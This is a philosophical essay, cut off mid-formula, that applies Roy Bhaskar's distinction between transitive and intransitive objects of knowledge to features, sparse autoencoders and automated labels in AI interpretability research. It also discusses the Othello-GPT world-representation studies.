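# Transitive and intransitive objects of knowledge in AI interpretability

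## Bhaskar's distinction and how features are found and labelled

In the philosophy of science, the *intransitive objects* of knowledge are the things a science studies, and the *transitive objects* are the materials it works with, such as established facts, theories, models and techniques. The English philosopher Roy Bhaskar (1944–2014) introduced both terms in *A Realist Theory of Science*, a book that inspired critical realism. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. They report finding "features" in these numbers, such as a pattern for the colour blue or for refusing a request. Bhaskar's distinction lets us ask whether such a feature belongs to the network or to the researchers' account of it.

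People design the procedure that trains a neural network, and the procedure sets the numbers inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers therefore have to infer what an internal number stands for, and then find words for it.

### Transitive and intransitive objects

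Bhaskar (1975) began from a puzzle about knowledge. Knowledge is a social product, like a car or an armchair, which people make using skills and standards that change over time. But it is also knowledge *of* things that people do not make. One of his examples is the specific gravity of mercury. Mercury is about 13.6 times as dense as water. It was so before anyone weighed it, and would still be so if human beings died out. This ratio is an intransitive object. The figure "13.6" in a handbook, the choice of water as the standard and the laboratory balance are all on the transitive side.

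Bhaskar used Darwin's theory of natural selection to illustrate transitive objects. He borrowed Aristotle's idea of a material cause, which is what a thing is made from, such as the bronze of a statue. Darwin's materials included the facts of natural variation, the theory of how breeders select domestic animals, and Malthus's theory of population. He worked these up into knowledge of a process too slow and complex for anyone to watch. Darwin produced the theory but not the process, which had been running for millions of years. Later biologists then used his theory as raw material for their own work.

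The distinction concerns the part that something plays in an inquiry. A historian of biology, for example, can study Darwin's concepts, which are then what the inquiry is about. The distinction is often glossed as "concepts versus things", which wrongly suggests that it sorts the world into two kinds of stuff. The gloss is also too narrow, since Darwin's materials included facts, and a technique for weighing mercury is no more a concept than the mercury is. Irwin explains in the *WSCR Glossary*, a primer on Bhaskar's vocabulary, that for Bhaskar a fact is an event or situation as somebody has conceptualised it. A world without intelligent beings would therefore still have events, but no facts.

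Bhaskar argued from experiments that intransitive objects exist. A scientist in a laboratory shuts out interfering causes so that the effect of one mechanism appears regularly. The scientist brings about this sequence of events, which would not otherwise have occurred. But if the scientist also brought about the law behind it, they could learn nothing from the experiment about the world outside the laboratory. Bhaskar concluded that experimental practice makes sense only if the mechanisms exist and act independently of it.

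This argument is about what scientists presuppose, and someone who wants less from science need not accept it. Constructive empiricists hold that a theory need only get the observable results right. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe how this attitude would apply to interpretability in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in the field. A researcher who adopts it can use a tool's output for prediction and control without claiming that the output shows the model's real internal concepts. They add that the researcher must then be honest about what the tools deliver.

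Unlike mercury, networks are made by people. But a network trained to translate French computes the same numbers for the same sentence whether or not an interpretability researcher ever looks at it. It is "intransitive" in the sense that matters here because it exists and acts independently of the inquiry into it.

Bhaskar named a mistake that goes with each side of the distinction. One is the *epistemic fallacy*, which treats a question about what exists as a question about what we know. An example is saying that "mercury has a specific gravity of 13.6" just means that people who weigh it get 13.6. In interpretability, someone would commit the fallacy by saying that "the network has a pattern for refusal" just means that a researcher's classifier can detect refusal. On that view, training a new classifier would change what the network had contained all along.

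The converse is the *ontic fallacy*, which Irwin traces to Bhaskar's later book *Scientific Realism and Human Emancipation*. It treats knowledge as a direct relation between a person and the world, and so leaves out the work of making new knowledge from old. A reader commits it by taking the words "refusal of harmful requests" on a researcher's screen as something the network itself displayed, forgetting the software, the sample of texts and the choice of words that came in between.

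According to Irwin, Bhaskar thought that classical empiricism combined the two mistakes by first reducing the world to experience and then projecting that experience back onto the world as objective data. Interpretability researchers can do the same if they define a feature as whatever their tool returns and then report what it returns as parts of the network.

### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer computes new lists from the earlier ones. An *activation* is the list at one layer for one input or, in a language model, usually for one token of the input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, so an activation taken from the stream combines the output of all the layers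 before it.

Each position in such a list may correspond to one neuron, but neurons mostly don't stand for one thing each. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This can work because any one stretch of text has only a few of the properties.

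If properties correspond to combinations of neurons, researchers need to look for a *direction*. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. For example, an activation might have two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction might be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so the activation lies 5 units along that direction. If this figure is high for texts about the sea and near zero for everything else, the direction tracks the sea.

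The hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions has a strong version (all concepts do) and a weak one (some do). Barez and colleagues note that networks may also encode concepts in curved surfaces in the same space. They also warn that finding one direction that moves a model towards or away from refusal does not show that this direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

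### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is the easiest way to find a direction for a property the researcher has already chosen. The researcher gathers activations from inputs with known answers, such as prompts that the model refused and prompts that it obeyed, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier is linear, its weights are a direction.

A successful probe shows that a layer's activations contain the information the probe was trained to find. Joshi and colleagues point out that if a probe can decode refusal from a layer, this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activation and the refusal. They also cite work on BERT, an older language model from which a linear probe can read a word's part of speech with over 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang then gave words random labels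 with no linguistic content and found that probes could fit those well too, so some of a probe's success may come from its own capacity to memorise. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from the activations and measured how much the model's performance suffered. They found no correlation between how easily a probe could extract a property and how much the model depended on it.

An *intervention* is a change to an activation while the network runs, such as removing it to see what happens. A researcher can set a neuron to zero or to its average value, or copy in the value it took on another input. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives a simple example. Suppose a model reliably completes "The year after Y is" with the next year, and someone claims that one neuron carries the concept of years. A researcher can test this by running the model on one year,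 replacing the neuron's value with its value from a different year, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. The share of swaps that succeed measures how far the neuron passes the year along. *Steering* is an intervention that pushes activations along a direction to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it refuse more.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this kind of test part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation and treats probes only as useful clues. Much as in Bhaskar's laboratory, the researcher produces an event that would not otherwise have happened, such as a wrong year or a sudden refusal, to learn about a mechanism that the researcher did not produce.

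Interventions also have limits. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention shows that changing the model at one point alters the output under the conditions tested. It doesn't establish whether this is *the* mechanism or whether the effect will hold for new prompts. Probing and intervention results can also differ, since a direction that works very well for a probe sometimes gives no reliable control when researchers steer with it.

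### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to ask for. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to get a list of directions without deciding beforehand what they should stand for. It is a second, separate network. Researchers train it on a large store of activations from the first, and its task is to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long dictionary. Its calculation takes two lines:

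h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x′ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation, a list of d numbers. The encoder, in the first line, subtracts a fixed offset b_D, multiplies by a table of weights W_E, adds a second offset b_E and applies a function f. A common choice of f is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, h, is a longer list of m numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary. These entries are the *latents*, and a latent is active on an input when its number in h is above zero. The decoder, in the second line, turns h back into a list of d numbers, x′, which should be close to x. Each column of the table W_D is a direction in the original space, and x′ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's number in h, plus the offset b_D.

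Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this quantity small, on average, over the stored activations:

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses, so it penalizes activity. If we leave out the offsets and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the earlier activation (3, 4) can be reconstructed perfectly in more than one way. One reconstruction uses the first direction 3 times and the second 4 times, for a total activity of 7. Another uses only the third direction, 5 times, for a total of 5. The penalty is smaller for the second reconstruction, which is how it steers training towards directions that account for an activation on their own.

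The penalty also distorts the reconstruction. With only the third latent active, at a value a, the quantity becomes (5 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent settles at 4.5, so the rebuilt activation falls short of the real one. With λ = 10, the latent falls to 0. Without the penalty, an SAE with 1,024 latents could copy a 512-number activation perfectly by giving two latents to each number, one for when it is positive and one for when it is negative, but those latents would only repeat the original neurons. Sparsity makes the dictionary readable but the reconstruction less accurate, so the researcher has to balance the two.

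Designers also usually fix the length of each column at 1, because otherwise halving every latent and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some drop the penalty and instead keep only the k largest latents for each activation, with k commonly between 32 and 150. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The training data doesn't determine a single dictionary, so two SAEs for the same layer can end up with different ones.

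Part of a dictionary may correspond to nothing, because some latents never or almost never activate. Barez and colleagues report that these can make up between a tenth and a half of a poorly tuned SAE. Bricken and colleagues also worried about the opposite failure. Finding the best sparse code for an activation is computationally very hard, and they feared that the stronger methods might recover patterns that the language model itself cannot use. They chose the SAE partly because it is weak. Its encoder resembles a layer of the model, so it should extract roughly what the model can.

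By their standard, a good dictionary should let one say which inputs activate a latent and what changes downstream when its value changes, and the two accounts should agree. The dictionary as a whole should also account for a good share of what the layer does. Training tests none of this directly. The SAE is trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so the effects on output can serve as an independent check.

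### Labels

A trained SAE is a table of numbers. Each latent has a column of weights and a record of when it was active, but no name. *SAGE* (2025), which presents a system for naming latents, defines the task as finding a natural-language explanation of the input patterns that make a given latent activate. Because a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, researchers mostly leave the labelling to another language model.

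The method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which applied it to neurons before SAEs became common. First, the researcher runs a large collection of texts through the network, records how strongly the unit responds at each token, and keeps the texts with the highest values. Next, a language model receives these texts, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common, which becomes the label. Finally, a model that sees only the label and some text predicts where the unit will be active, and the label's score measures how well the prediction matches the real activations. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score the labels. It released them for every neuron in GPT-2 and called them "imperfect".

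Labels can also be scored with less computation. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a method in which Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, reads 20 snippets that activate a latent and describes their common theme. The same model then gets this label and five snippets, and has to pick the snippet that fits. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the model did significantly better using the labels.

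A poor label can pass such a test. For example, a latent that is active only on prices might be labelled "numbers". If the other four snippets contain no numbers, this label still picks out the right one, and the test doesn't reveal that the label is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which proposes a new way to train the labelling model, lists such over-generalisation among the common faults of automated labels, along with outright invention. It also argues that the main bottleneck has moved from finding latents to describing them well. The system in *SAGE* responds by treating a label as a hypothesis. It drafts several, tests them against the latent and revises them, partly because one latent may respond to several unrelated patterns.

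Accurately predicting when a unit is active does not test what the unit does in the network. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, a good score shows only that the description separates activating from non-activating text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons by both activation and intervention. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions found little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied.

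### Three things called "feature"

Interpretability papers use the word "feature" at every stage of this process. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses it in what it calls the technical sense, for a unit in the SAE. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), features are human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the representation a feature, and rely on further evidence to determine whether a given one means anything. The meaning can also shift within a single work. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the model's activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Some pages later, they use "dead feature" for a dictionary entry that never activates, which could not be a feature by that definition.

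From here on, "feature" means a pattern in a network's activations that its later layers use, if there is such a pattern. A "latent" is one entry in a dictionary that somebody trained on those activations, and a "label" is a phrase such as "years" or "the colour blue".

The label, the SAE latent and the pattern in the network can each change without the others changing. Rewording a label doesn't alter the latent, and deleting the SAE doesn't alter the language model, which produces text without it. Errors can also enter separately. A latent might closely match a pattern in the network but have a bad label, or a label might describe exactly when a latent is active even though the network doesn't use anything corresponding to that latent.

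The network seems to belong on the intransitive side, and the latent and label on the transitive side, but the decoder column is harder to place. It came out of the SAE's training, yet it is a direction in the network's own space, and researchers can push the network along it. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats these weights as capturing how the language model represents the feature. But every combination of d numbers is a direction in that space, including countless ones that have no significance, so the direction's existence alone settles very little. Once a researcher steers with the column, it also helps produce the network's behaviour. Irwin's summary of Bhaskar allows for this, since it describes intransitive objects as acting independently of our knowledge except when we use that knowledge to intervene.

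The other difficulty is that one inquiry builds on another. A researcher studying the language model uses the SAE as an instrument, while a researcher labelling the SAE's latents is studying the latents themselves. A latent's pattern of activity exists before anyone labels it, and the label can describe it wrongly.

In discussing their own results, Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, but similar latents appeared in separately trained models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any one model. In Bhaskar's terms, the question is whether the object of knowledge is the pattern in the network, the latent in the dictionary or the words of the label, and which of these is a description of it.

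## Can a concept be an object of study?

Bhaskar's first examples of intransitive objects, which Richards lists in *On the Intransitive Objects of the Social (or Human) Sciences* (2017), were all physical: the specific gravity of mercury, electrolysis, the propagation of light, sound, and heavy bodies falling to earth. Bhaskar said such things would exist and act in the same way if there were no human beings. This is not true of a trained neural network, because people build it and much of what it learns comes from text that already uses human categories such as bridges, apologies and prime numbers. If a language model has something like a concept of politeness, that is because human writers had one first. Someone could reasonably object that a pattern learned this way belongs on the transitive side, with theories and concepts, and that Bhaskar never meant "intransitive" to cover it.

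Bhaskar soon relaxed the test. Richards follows the change through *A Realist Theory of Science* and into its successor, *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979). By then an object only had to be independent of the process by which people discover it. Bhaskar needed this looser version because the second book is about social science, and societies cannot exist without people. Critics complained that he had switched definitions, and he replied that his terms form a family and define one another.

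### Beliefs as objects

Ehrbar's *Annotations to Bhaskar's Possibility of Naturalism* reprints the chapter on societies with a running commentary. Early in the chapter, Bhaskar compares a magnet, F, with the thought of that magnet, T. Only the magnet moves iron filings; the thought comes out of a long history of science. Every science has to construct a T, but it doesn't follow that F exists only in thought. Bhaskar says he introduced the terms "transitive" and "intransitive" to mark this ambiguity in the phrase "object of knowledge".

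Many people believe that society is a construction of thought, though hardly anyone believes this of a magnetic field. The belief is more plausible for society because what people think helps to make it up. Cashing a cheque, for example, requires a banking system, which couldn't exist if nobody had any idea of money. But these are the thoughts of the people who take part, and the person studying them is usually somebody else. Kaidesoja (2009), in *Studies on Ontological and Methodological Foundations of Critical Realism*, uses the example of friendship, which depends on what the two friends think of each other but not usually on what a sociologist thinks about it.

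Studying people can still change them. Kaidesoja notes that people who read about the class they belong to may begin to act as a class, and that an economist's forecast can come true because it changes what consumers do. Bhaskar therefore distinguished *causal interdependence* (he wrote "interdependency") from *existential intransitivity*. Causal interdependence means that the process of producing knowledge and the process of producing its object affect each other, which happens only in some inquiries. Existential intransitivity means that once an object exists, its existence and properties do not depend on the investigation into it. Bhaskar considered this a condition of any investigation, in physics as much as in sociology. If an object exists at some time, he wrote, then "however it has been produced, it constitutes a possible object of scientific investigation". He added that the investigation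 might go on to "radically modify it".

The words "at some time" matter here. What economists wrote in the 1930s did much to shape today's economies, but an economist can still be right or wrong about those economies. A book published next year can change how they develop after that, but it can't change what they are now.

Bhaskar thought that two schools of social science had each neglected one of these ideas. Positivists, who wanted social science to work like physics, ignored the ways in which an inquiry and a society affect each other. Hermeneutic thinkers, who saw social science as the interpretation of meanings, failed to keep the object distinct from its interpretation. Bhaskar criticized the philosopher Peter Winch, who held that social science deals with concepts, reasons and rules, and so cannot be about causes. As Richards explains, Bhaskar replied that people produce concepts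 and that their reasons can cause what they do, so concepts and reasons belong to the world of causes and effects and can be objects of science. Bhaskar also thought that people are not always right about their own practices, and a speaker can, for example, use a grammar without being able to state its rules.

A villager may believe that an envious neighbour can dry up a cow by witchcraft. When a cow stops giving milk, the villager uses this idea to decide whom to suspect and which remedy to try. The idea is part of the villager's means of knowing, as Malthus's theory was part of Darwin's. For an anthropologist studying the village, the same idea is the object. Her own means include a notebook, some skill in the language and the English word "witchcraft", which may fit it badly. If she wrote that the villagers think witches always act on purpose, when in fact they think a witch can do harm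 without knowing it, she would be wrong about the belief, even though the belief itself is false.

The anthropologist's questions may also change what the villagers believe. Someone who had never wondered whether witches know what they are doing may work out an answer for her and then repeat it to the neighbours. This is causal interdependence, and it will make the next anthropologist's work harder. But her questions did not create the beliefs the villagers held before she arrived.

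### From the village to the network

The same reasoning applies to a network that translates English into French. French speakers say *tu* to a friend or a child, and *vous* to a stranger or to more than one person. To choose correctly, the network has to track something about who is being spoken to. Suppose training has produced a direction in its activations that the choice depends on. French speakers' idea of politeness helped shape this direction through the sentences they wrote. The network uses the direction as a means of translating. A researcher studies it as an object, and uses a probe or a sparse autoencoder and the label "formality" as means. The label may well be wrong. If the direction is also active on "you two", it tracks whatever calls for *vous*, and no everyday English word covers both politeness and plurality.

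The pattern's human origin explains how it got there but doesn't settle whether it exists now or what it responds to. Bhaskar's statement is also conditional, and the condition matters more for networks than for villages, because nobody doubts that villagers have beliefs. Existential intransitivity means that a pattern for *vous*, if the network has one, doesn't depend on the research into it, but this gives no reason to think that any particular latent has captured such a pattern.

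Unlike the villager, the network can't tell the researcher that a description is wrong, and perhaps it understands nothing at all. The argument doesn't depend on that. It needs only something with definite properties that a description can get wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a suitable standard, which they adapt from earlier work by Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

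- It carries information about the property.
- The network does worse at its task when a researcher removes that information.
- A researcher can make the network mistake one case for another by copying the pattern across.

To test the last condition, one could copy the pattern from a sentence addressed to a stranger into a sentence addressed to a child, and check whether the model then addresses the child as *vous*.

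In some ways a network is easier to study than a village. Reading its activations doesn't change its weights, so a researcher can keep a copy and repeat an experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a natural science with unusual objects, since networks are mathematical functions that people make. Researchers know every weight but still have to experiment, because there is no obvious way to predict from the weights how the network will handle new cases.

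Bhaskar's view of causal powers helps explain how a network can have a pattern for *vous* even when it is stored on a disk, with weights but no activations. In Kaidesoja's example, water has the power to put out fires because of its chemical structure, and it keeps that power when there is no fire. Similarly, the stored weights fix what the network would compute for any sentence.

Causal interdependence arises when researchers act on what they find. They may retrain a model to weaken a pattern, or their paper on refusal may end up in a later model's training data. A saved copy of the original model is still the object that the first study described, and the altered model is a new object. A concept and the pattern it names are harder to separate when researchers invent a word for the pattern and train a model to use it, since that training may help create the pattern.

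### The argument from experiment

Bhaskar argued from experiment that scientists bring about a sequence of events but not the law behind it. Duindam, in *Bhaskar contra Kant*, quotes him as giving experimenters two tasks, triggering a mechanism and stopping anything else from interfering with it. To find out how the pressure of a gas depends on its temperature, for example, a scientist can seal the gas in a rigid vessel and heat it. The pressure then rises in step with the temperature every time. Bhaskar called such an arrangement a closed system. Most systems outside laboratories are open, and there a gas may leak or expand as it warms, so the pattern disappears. Physicists nevertheless hold that the law applies to gases everywhere. This would make no sense if the law were only the regular sequence of events, because that sequence rarely occurs unless an experimenter arranges it. Bhaskar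 concluded that the law describes how gases tend to behave because of their structure, both inside and outside the vessel.

An intervention on a network has the same parts. A researcher triggers a mechanism by copying the *vous* pattern into a sentence addressed to a child, and excludes other causes by keeping the rest of the sentence the same. The researcher causes the mistranslation but does not create the network's way of responding to the change, which is to produce *vous* rather than gibberish.

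The step from the sealed vessel to the open air is harder to match in interpretability. Bhaskar's argument needs a mechanism that also works outside experiments. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention can also change how the rest of the network processes the altered activation. The effect may then partly reflect where the researcher took the new value from, or how strongly they applied it. If a researcher pushes an activation far outside its usual range, the network may do something it never does in ordinary use, which is one reason successful steering is weaker evidence for a feature than it looks.

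Conversely, removing a pattern may change nothing because another route through the network performs the same function. Bhaskar described a similar problem in open systems, where one mechanism can hide the effect of another that is still active.

Duindam objects to the argument from a Kantian position. Kant held that we know things only as they appear to beings with minds like ours, which order experience in space and time and by concepts such as cause. Bhaskar wanted to show that science knows things as they are in themselves. In one of his examples, the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watch a sunrise. Brahe sees the sun come up and Kepler sees the rim of the earth drop away, and Bhaskar concludes that there must be something they both see. Duindam agrees that they both see the sun, but points out that a Kantian can accept this too, because two people with the same kind of mind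 can see one object differently without either seeing it as it is in itself.

According to Duindam, the argument from experiment has the same weakness. Bhaskar thought that if our minds supplied the order in nature, all experience would be orderly, and nobody would need to apply laboratory results to the world outside. But applying them there already assumes that the same laws hold outside, whether the order comes from our minds or from nature. A mind that brings the concept of cause to experience still has to find out that sparks ignite dry wood but not wet wood.

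This seems right as a reply to Bhaskar's stronger claim, but interpretability researchers need only a much weaker one. Duindam takes "intransitive" to mean independent of human minds altogether. The claim about the *vous* pattern is only that it existed before the researcher looked and would have been the same if the researcher had used a different probe. A Kantian can accept this, just as they can accept that the sun did not depend on Kepler's astronomy.

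Kaidesoja objects to the form of the argument. Bhaskar argued "transcendentally", by asking what the world must be like for experiments to make sense. In Kant's work, such arguments are tied to the idealism that Bhaskar rejected. Bhaskar's description of scientific practice also fits classical physics and chemistry best, and Kaidesoja suggests that starting from modern biology might have led Bhaskar to a rather different theory. Kaidesoja proposes to keep the conclusion as an inference to the best explanation. Mechanisms that exist independently of us would then be our best explanation of scientific practice, and that explanation could turn out to be wrong.

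The weaker version suits interpretability better because it treats "the network has a pattern for *vous*" as one of several possible explanations of the experimental results. The intervention may simply have damaged the network, or the pattern may track some other difference between the sentences. Researchers can't rule out these alternatives with a general argument about science and have to do so separately for each network.

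### Three rival views

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks contain explanations as well as mechanisms, and that researchers can extract these explanations. Their term "ur-explanation" means the ideal account of how a network gets from input to output through its own internal steps. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" if the values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there, so matching the final output is not enough. For example, one pupil may know by heart that 7 × 8 is 56, while another adds up seven eights. They give the same answer, but a faithful explanation of how one pupil got it would be unfaithful to the other.

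This gives researchers something definite to check, but the definition is not enough on its own. A complete copy of the network would match the network perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they explain, so somebody has to decide how much detail to leave out. They accept this, and quote Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that every tool depends on some theory. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are sparse and correspond to directions in activation space.

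"Explanation" is an awkward word for what is inside the network. The steps of a computation happen whether or not anyone understands them, but an explanation has to be in terms that somebody can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss "alien concepts", which a network might rely on but no human could grasp. They conjecture that few or none of these are vital to how networks behave, and leave the proof to others. If some are vital, a network could contain a mechanism that nobody can turn into an explanation. This possibility is easier to describe if "mechanism" and "explanation" have separate meanings.

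Pragmatists ask instead whether an interpretation is useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. Nanda recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning. A commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

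This is advice about which research to do, and someone who believes that features are real can follow it. A stronger kind of pragmatism, which Joshi and colleagues trace to William James and John Dewey, treats two theories as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions and interventions. On that view, once an engineer can use the label "formality" to control the choice between *tu* and *vous*, there is no further question about whether the network really has a pattern for formality.

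Joshi and colleagues reject a wholly pragmatic approach. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the real task only if the method has picked up something that matters in both. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. The engineer would have the same trouble with the first sentence addressed to two close friends, which needs *vous* because there are two of them, even though it is informal. A pragmatist can correctly answer that this failure is a practical difference, so a test of usefulness does catch it. But the test catches it late unless somebody has already asked what the pattern responds to, which is a question about the network.

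Joshi and colleagues are not straightforward realists either, since they think evidence can establish the structure that all equally good descriptions share, but leave open which entities exist. What researchers can discover also depends on their tools. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised. Researchers can't tell them apart until they have a magnet. On Bhaskar's view, the one filing was magnetised before anyone brought the magnet.

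The philosopher Karen Barad argues that observer, instrument and object are not separate things with definite boundaries before they meet. This view, which Barad calls "agential realism", draws on quantum physics, in which particles sent through two slits build up a striped pattern only if the experimenter does not measure which slit they pass through. In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji (2026) apply agential realism to methods for explaining AI. They argue that interpretations likewise emerge from the encounter between a model, the people studying it, their tools and the setting. In their view there is no stable "edge detector" neuron, only an activation that seems related to edges given people's existing knowledge and conventions.

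Morreale and colleagues make a good case about labels. They point out that one published analysis of a language model groups several features under the name "Michael Jordan", though some respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. They also cite evidence that a single method can produce incompatible explanations of the same network. Bhaskar could accept all of this, since he too thought that people make knowledge out of the materials they have.

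But the Michael Jordan example also counts against their larger claim. The label is bad because the units respond to air conditioners, and they did so while the researchers were calling them "Michael Jordan". If the responses had come into being with the interpretation, it could not have been wrong about them. Morreale and colleagues also draw on Fazi's argument that human and machine abstractions have no common standard of comparison. This seems to assume that machine abstractions have a character independent of any encounter with us.

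A defender of Barad could reply that these responses depend on a dictionary that somebody trained and on texts that somebody chose. That is true, and it is a good reason to count a latent as part of the researcher's instrument until there is evidence that it matches something in the network. But once the dictionary and the texts are fixed, the label a person writes for the latent does not change how it responds.

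### What the distinction adds to "map and territory"

Some of these authors come close to Bhaskar's distinction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers must posit before they can discover them. Joshi and colleagues contrast explanations that describe what is really there with explanations that merely serve a purpose. They also mention "critical realism", but they mean Kant's rather than Bhaskar's. None of the works discussed here applies the terms "transitive" and "intransitive" to the features of neural networks.

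Bhaskar's term "transitive objects" covers more than the familiar saying that the map is not the territory. The saying works well as a warning against trusting a label and is much easier to remember, but it covers only the finished map. Transitive objects also include what goes into making one, such as the surveyor's instruments and older maps. In interpretability, these are the sparse autoencoder, the texts it was run on and the assumption of sparsity. Someone who finds a mistake in the result can then ask which of these it came from.

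A concept can be both a map and part of the territory, although the saying also suggests that it can only be a map. The villager's idea of witchcraft is a kind of map, but the anthropologist studies it as part of the territory. The *vous* pattern is likewise both the network's map and part of what the researcher studies. If the network treats a child as a stranger, the pattern misrepresents the person addressed, and an engineer may need to retrain the network. The researcher can also make a mistake, such as labeling the pattern "formality" when it also tracks plurality. The label then has to change, but the network can stay as it is.

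Finally, Bhaskar's idea of causal interdependence allows for researchers to change what they described by using the description, whereas a territory normally stays the same while people map it. An engineer might retrain the translator to strengthen the "formality" pattern, and the next researcher would then be studying a network shaped partly by the use of that label. That researcher could still discover that the label was wrong.

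## The Othello network and a corrected description

The *vous* pattern was an invented example. In a real case involving the board game Othello, researchers described a pattern in a network, got part of the description wrong, and corrected it while studying the same network. Othello is also easier to check than French politeness, because anyone who knows the rules can work out exactly what the network should track.

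In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One therefore has to replay the game to work out from a list of moves who owns which square.

### A network that never saw a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The training included no information that the tokens were squares, or that C4 lies next to B4. The researchers trained the main version only to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with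 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, and one that knew which squares were empty but guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. So the linear probes had found little beyond which squares were occupied. Probes with one extra, non-linear layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

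A flexible probe may compute the answer itself, a worry that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises about the Othello result. Li and colleagues had a partial answer, since the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network. Their interventions gave a better answer. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different disc. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrong move and each missing one. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

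Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and uses this representation to choose moves. They added that the representation seemed "nonlinear in an essential way".

### From colours to owners

The last point bothered Neel Nanda, who expected networks to represent things as directions. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a weekend he spent looking at individual neurons. Some seemed to change their meaning with every move. One responded to white on D1 and black on E2 when black was to play, and to black on D1 and white on E2 when white was to play. The colours are reversed between the two cases, but if "mine" means belonging to the player about to move, both are the same condition, with D1 "theirs" and E2 "mine".

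A short opening shows the difference. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Suppose black plays C5, white plays E6 and black plays F5. These moves turn over the discs on D5 and E5 but not those on D4 and E4.

| After the move | Next to play | D4 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | Black, theirs | White, mine |
| E6 | Black | Black, mine | White, theirs |
| F5 | White | Black, theirs | White, mine |

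The colours stay the same while the owners, in this sense, switch with every move. To see what this does to a linear probe, let r be +1 if the disc on a square is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let p be +1 if black is to play and −1 if white is. The colour is then the product p × r, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the activation carries p and r along two separate directions. A linear probe can only weight them and add, so its score is

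ap + br + k

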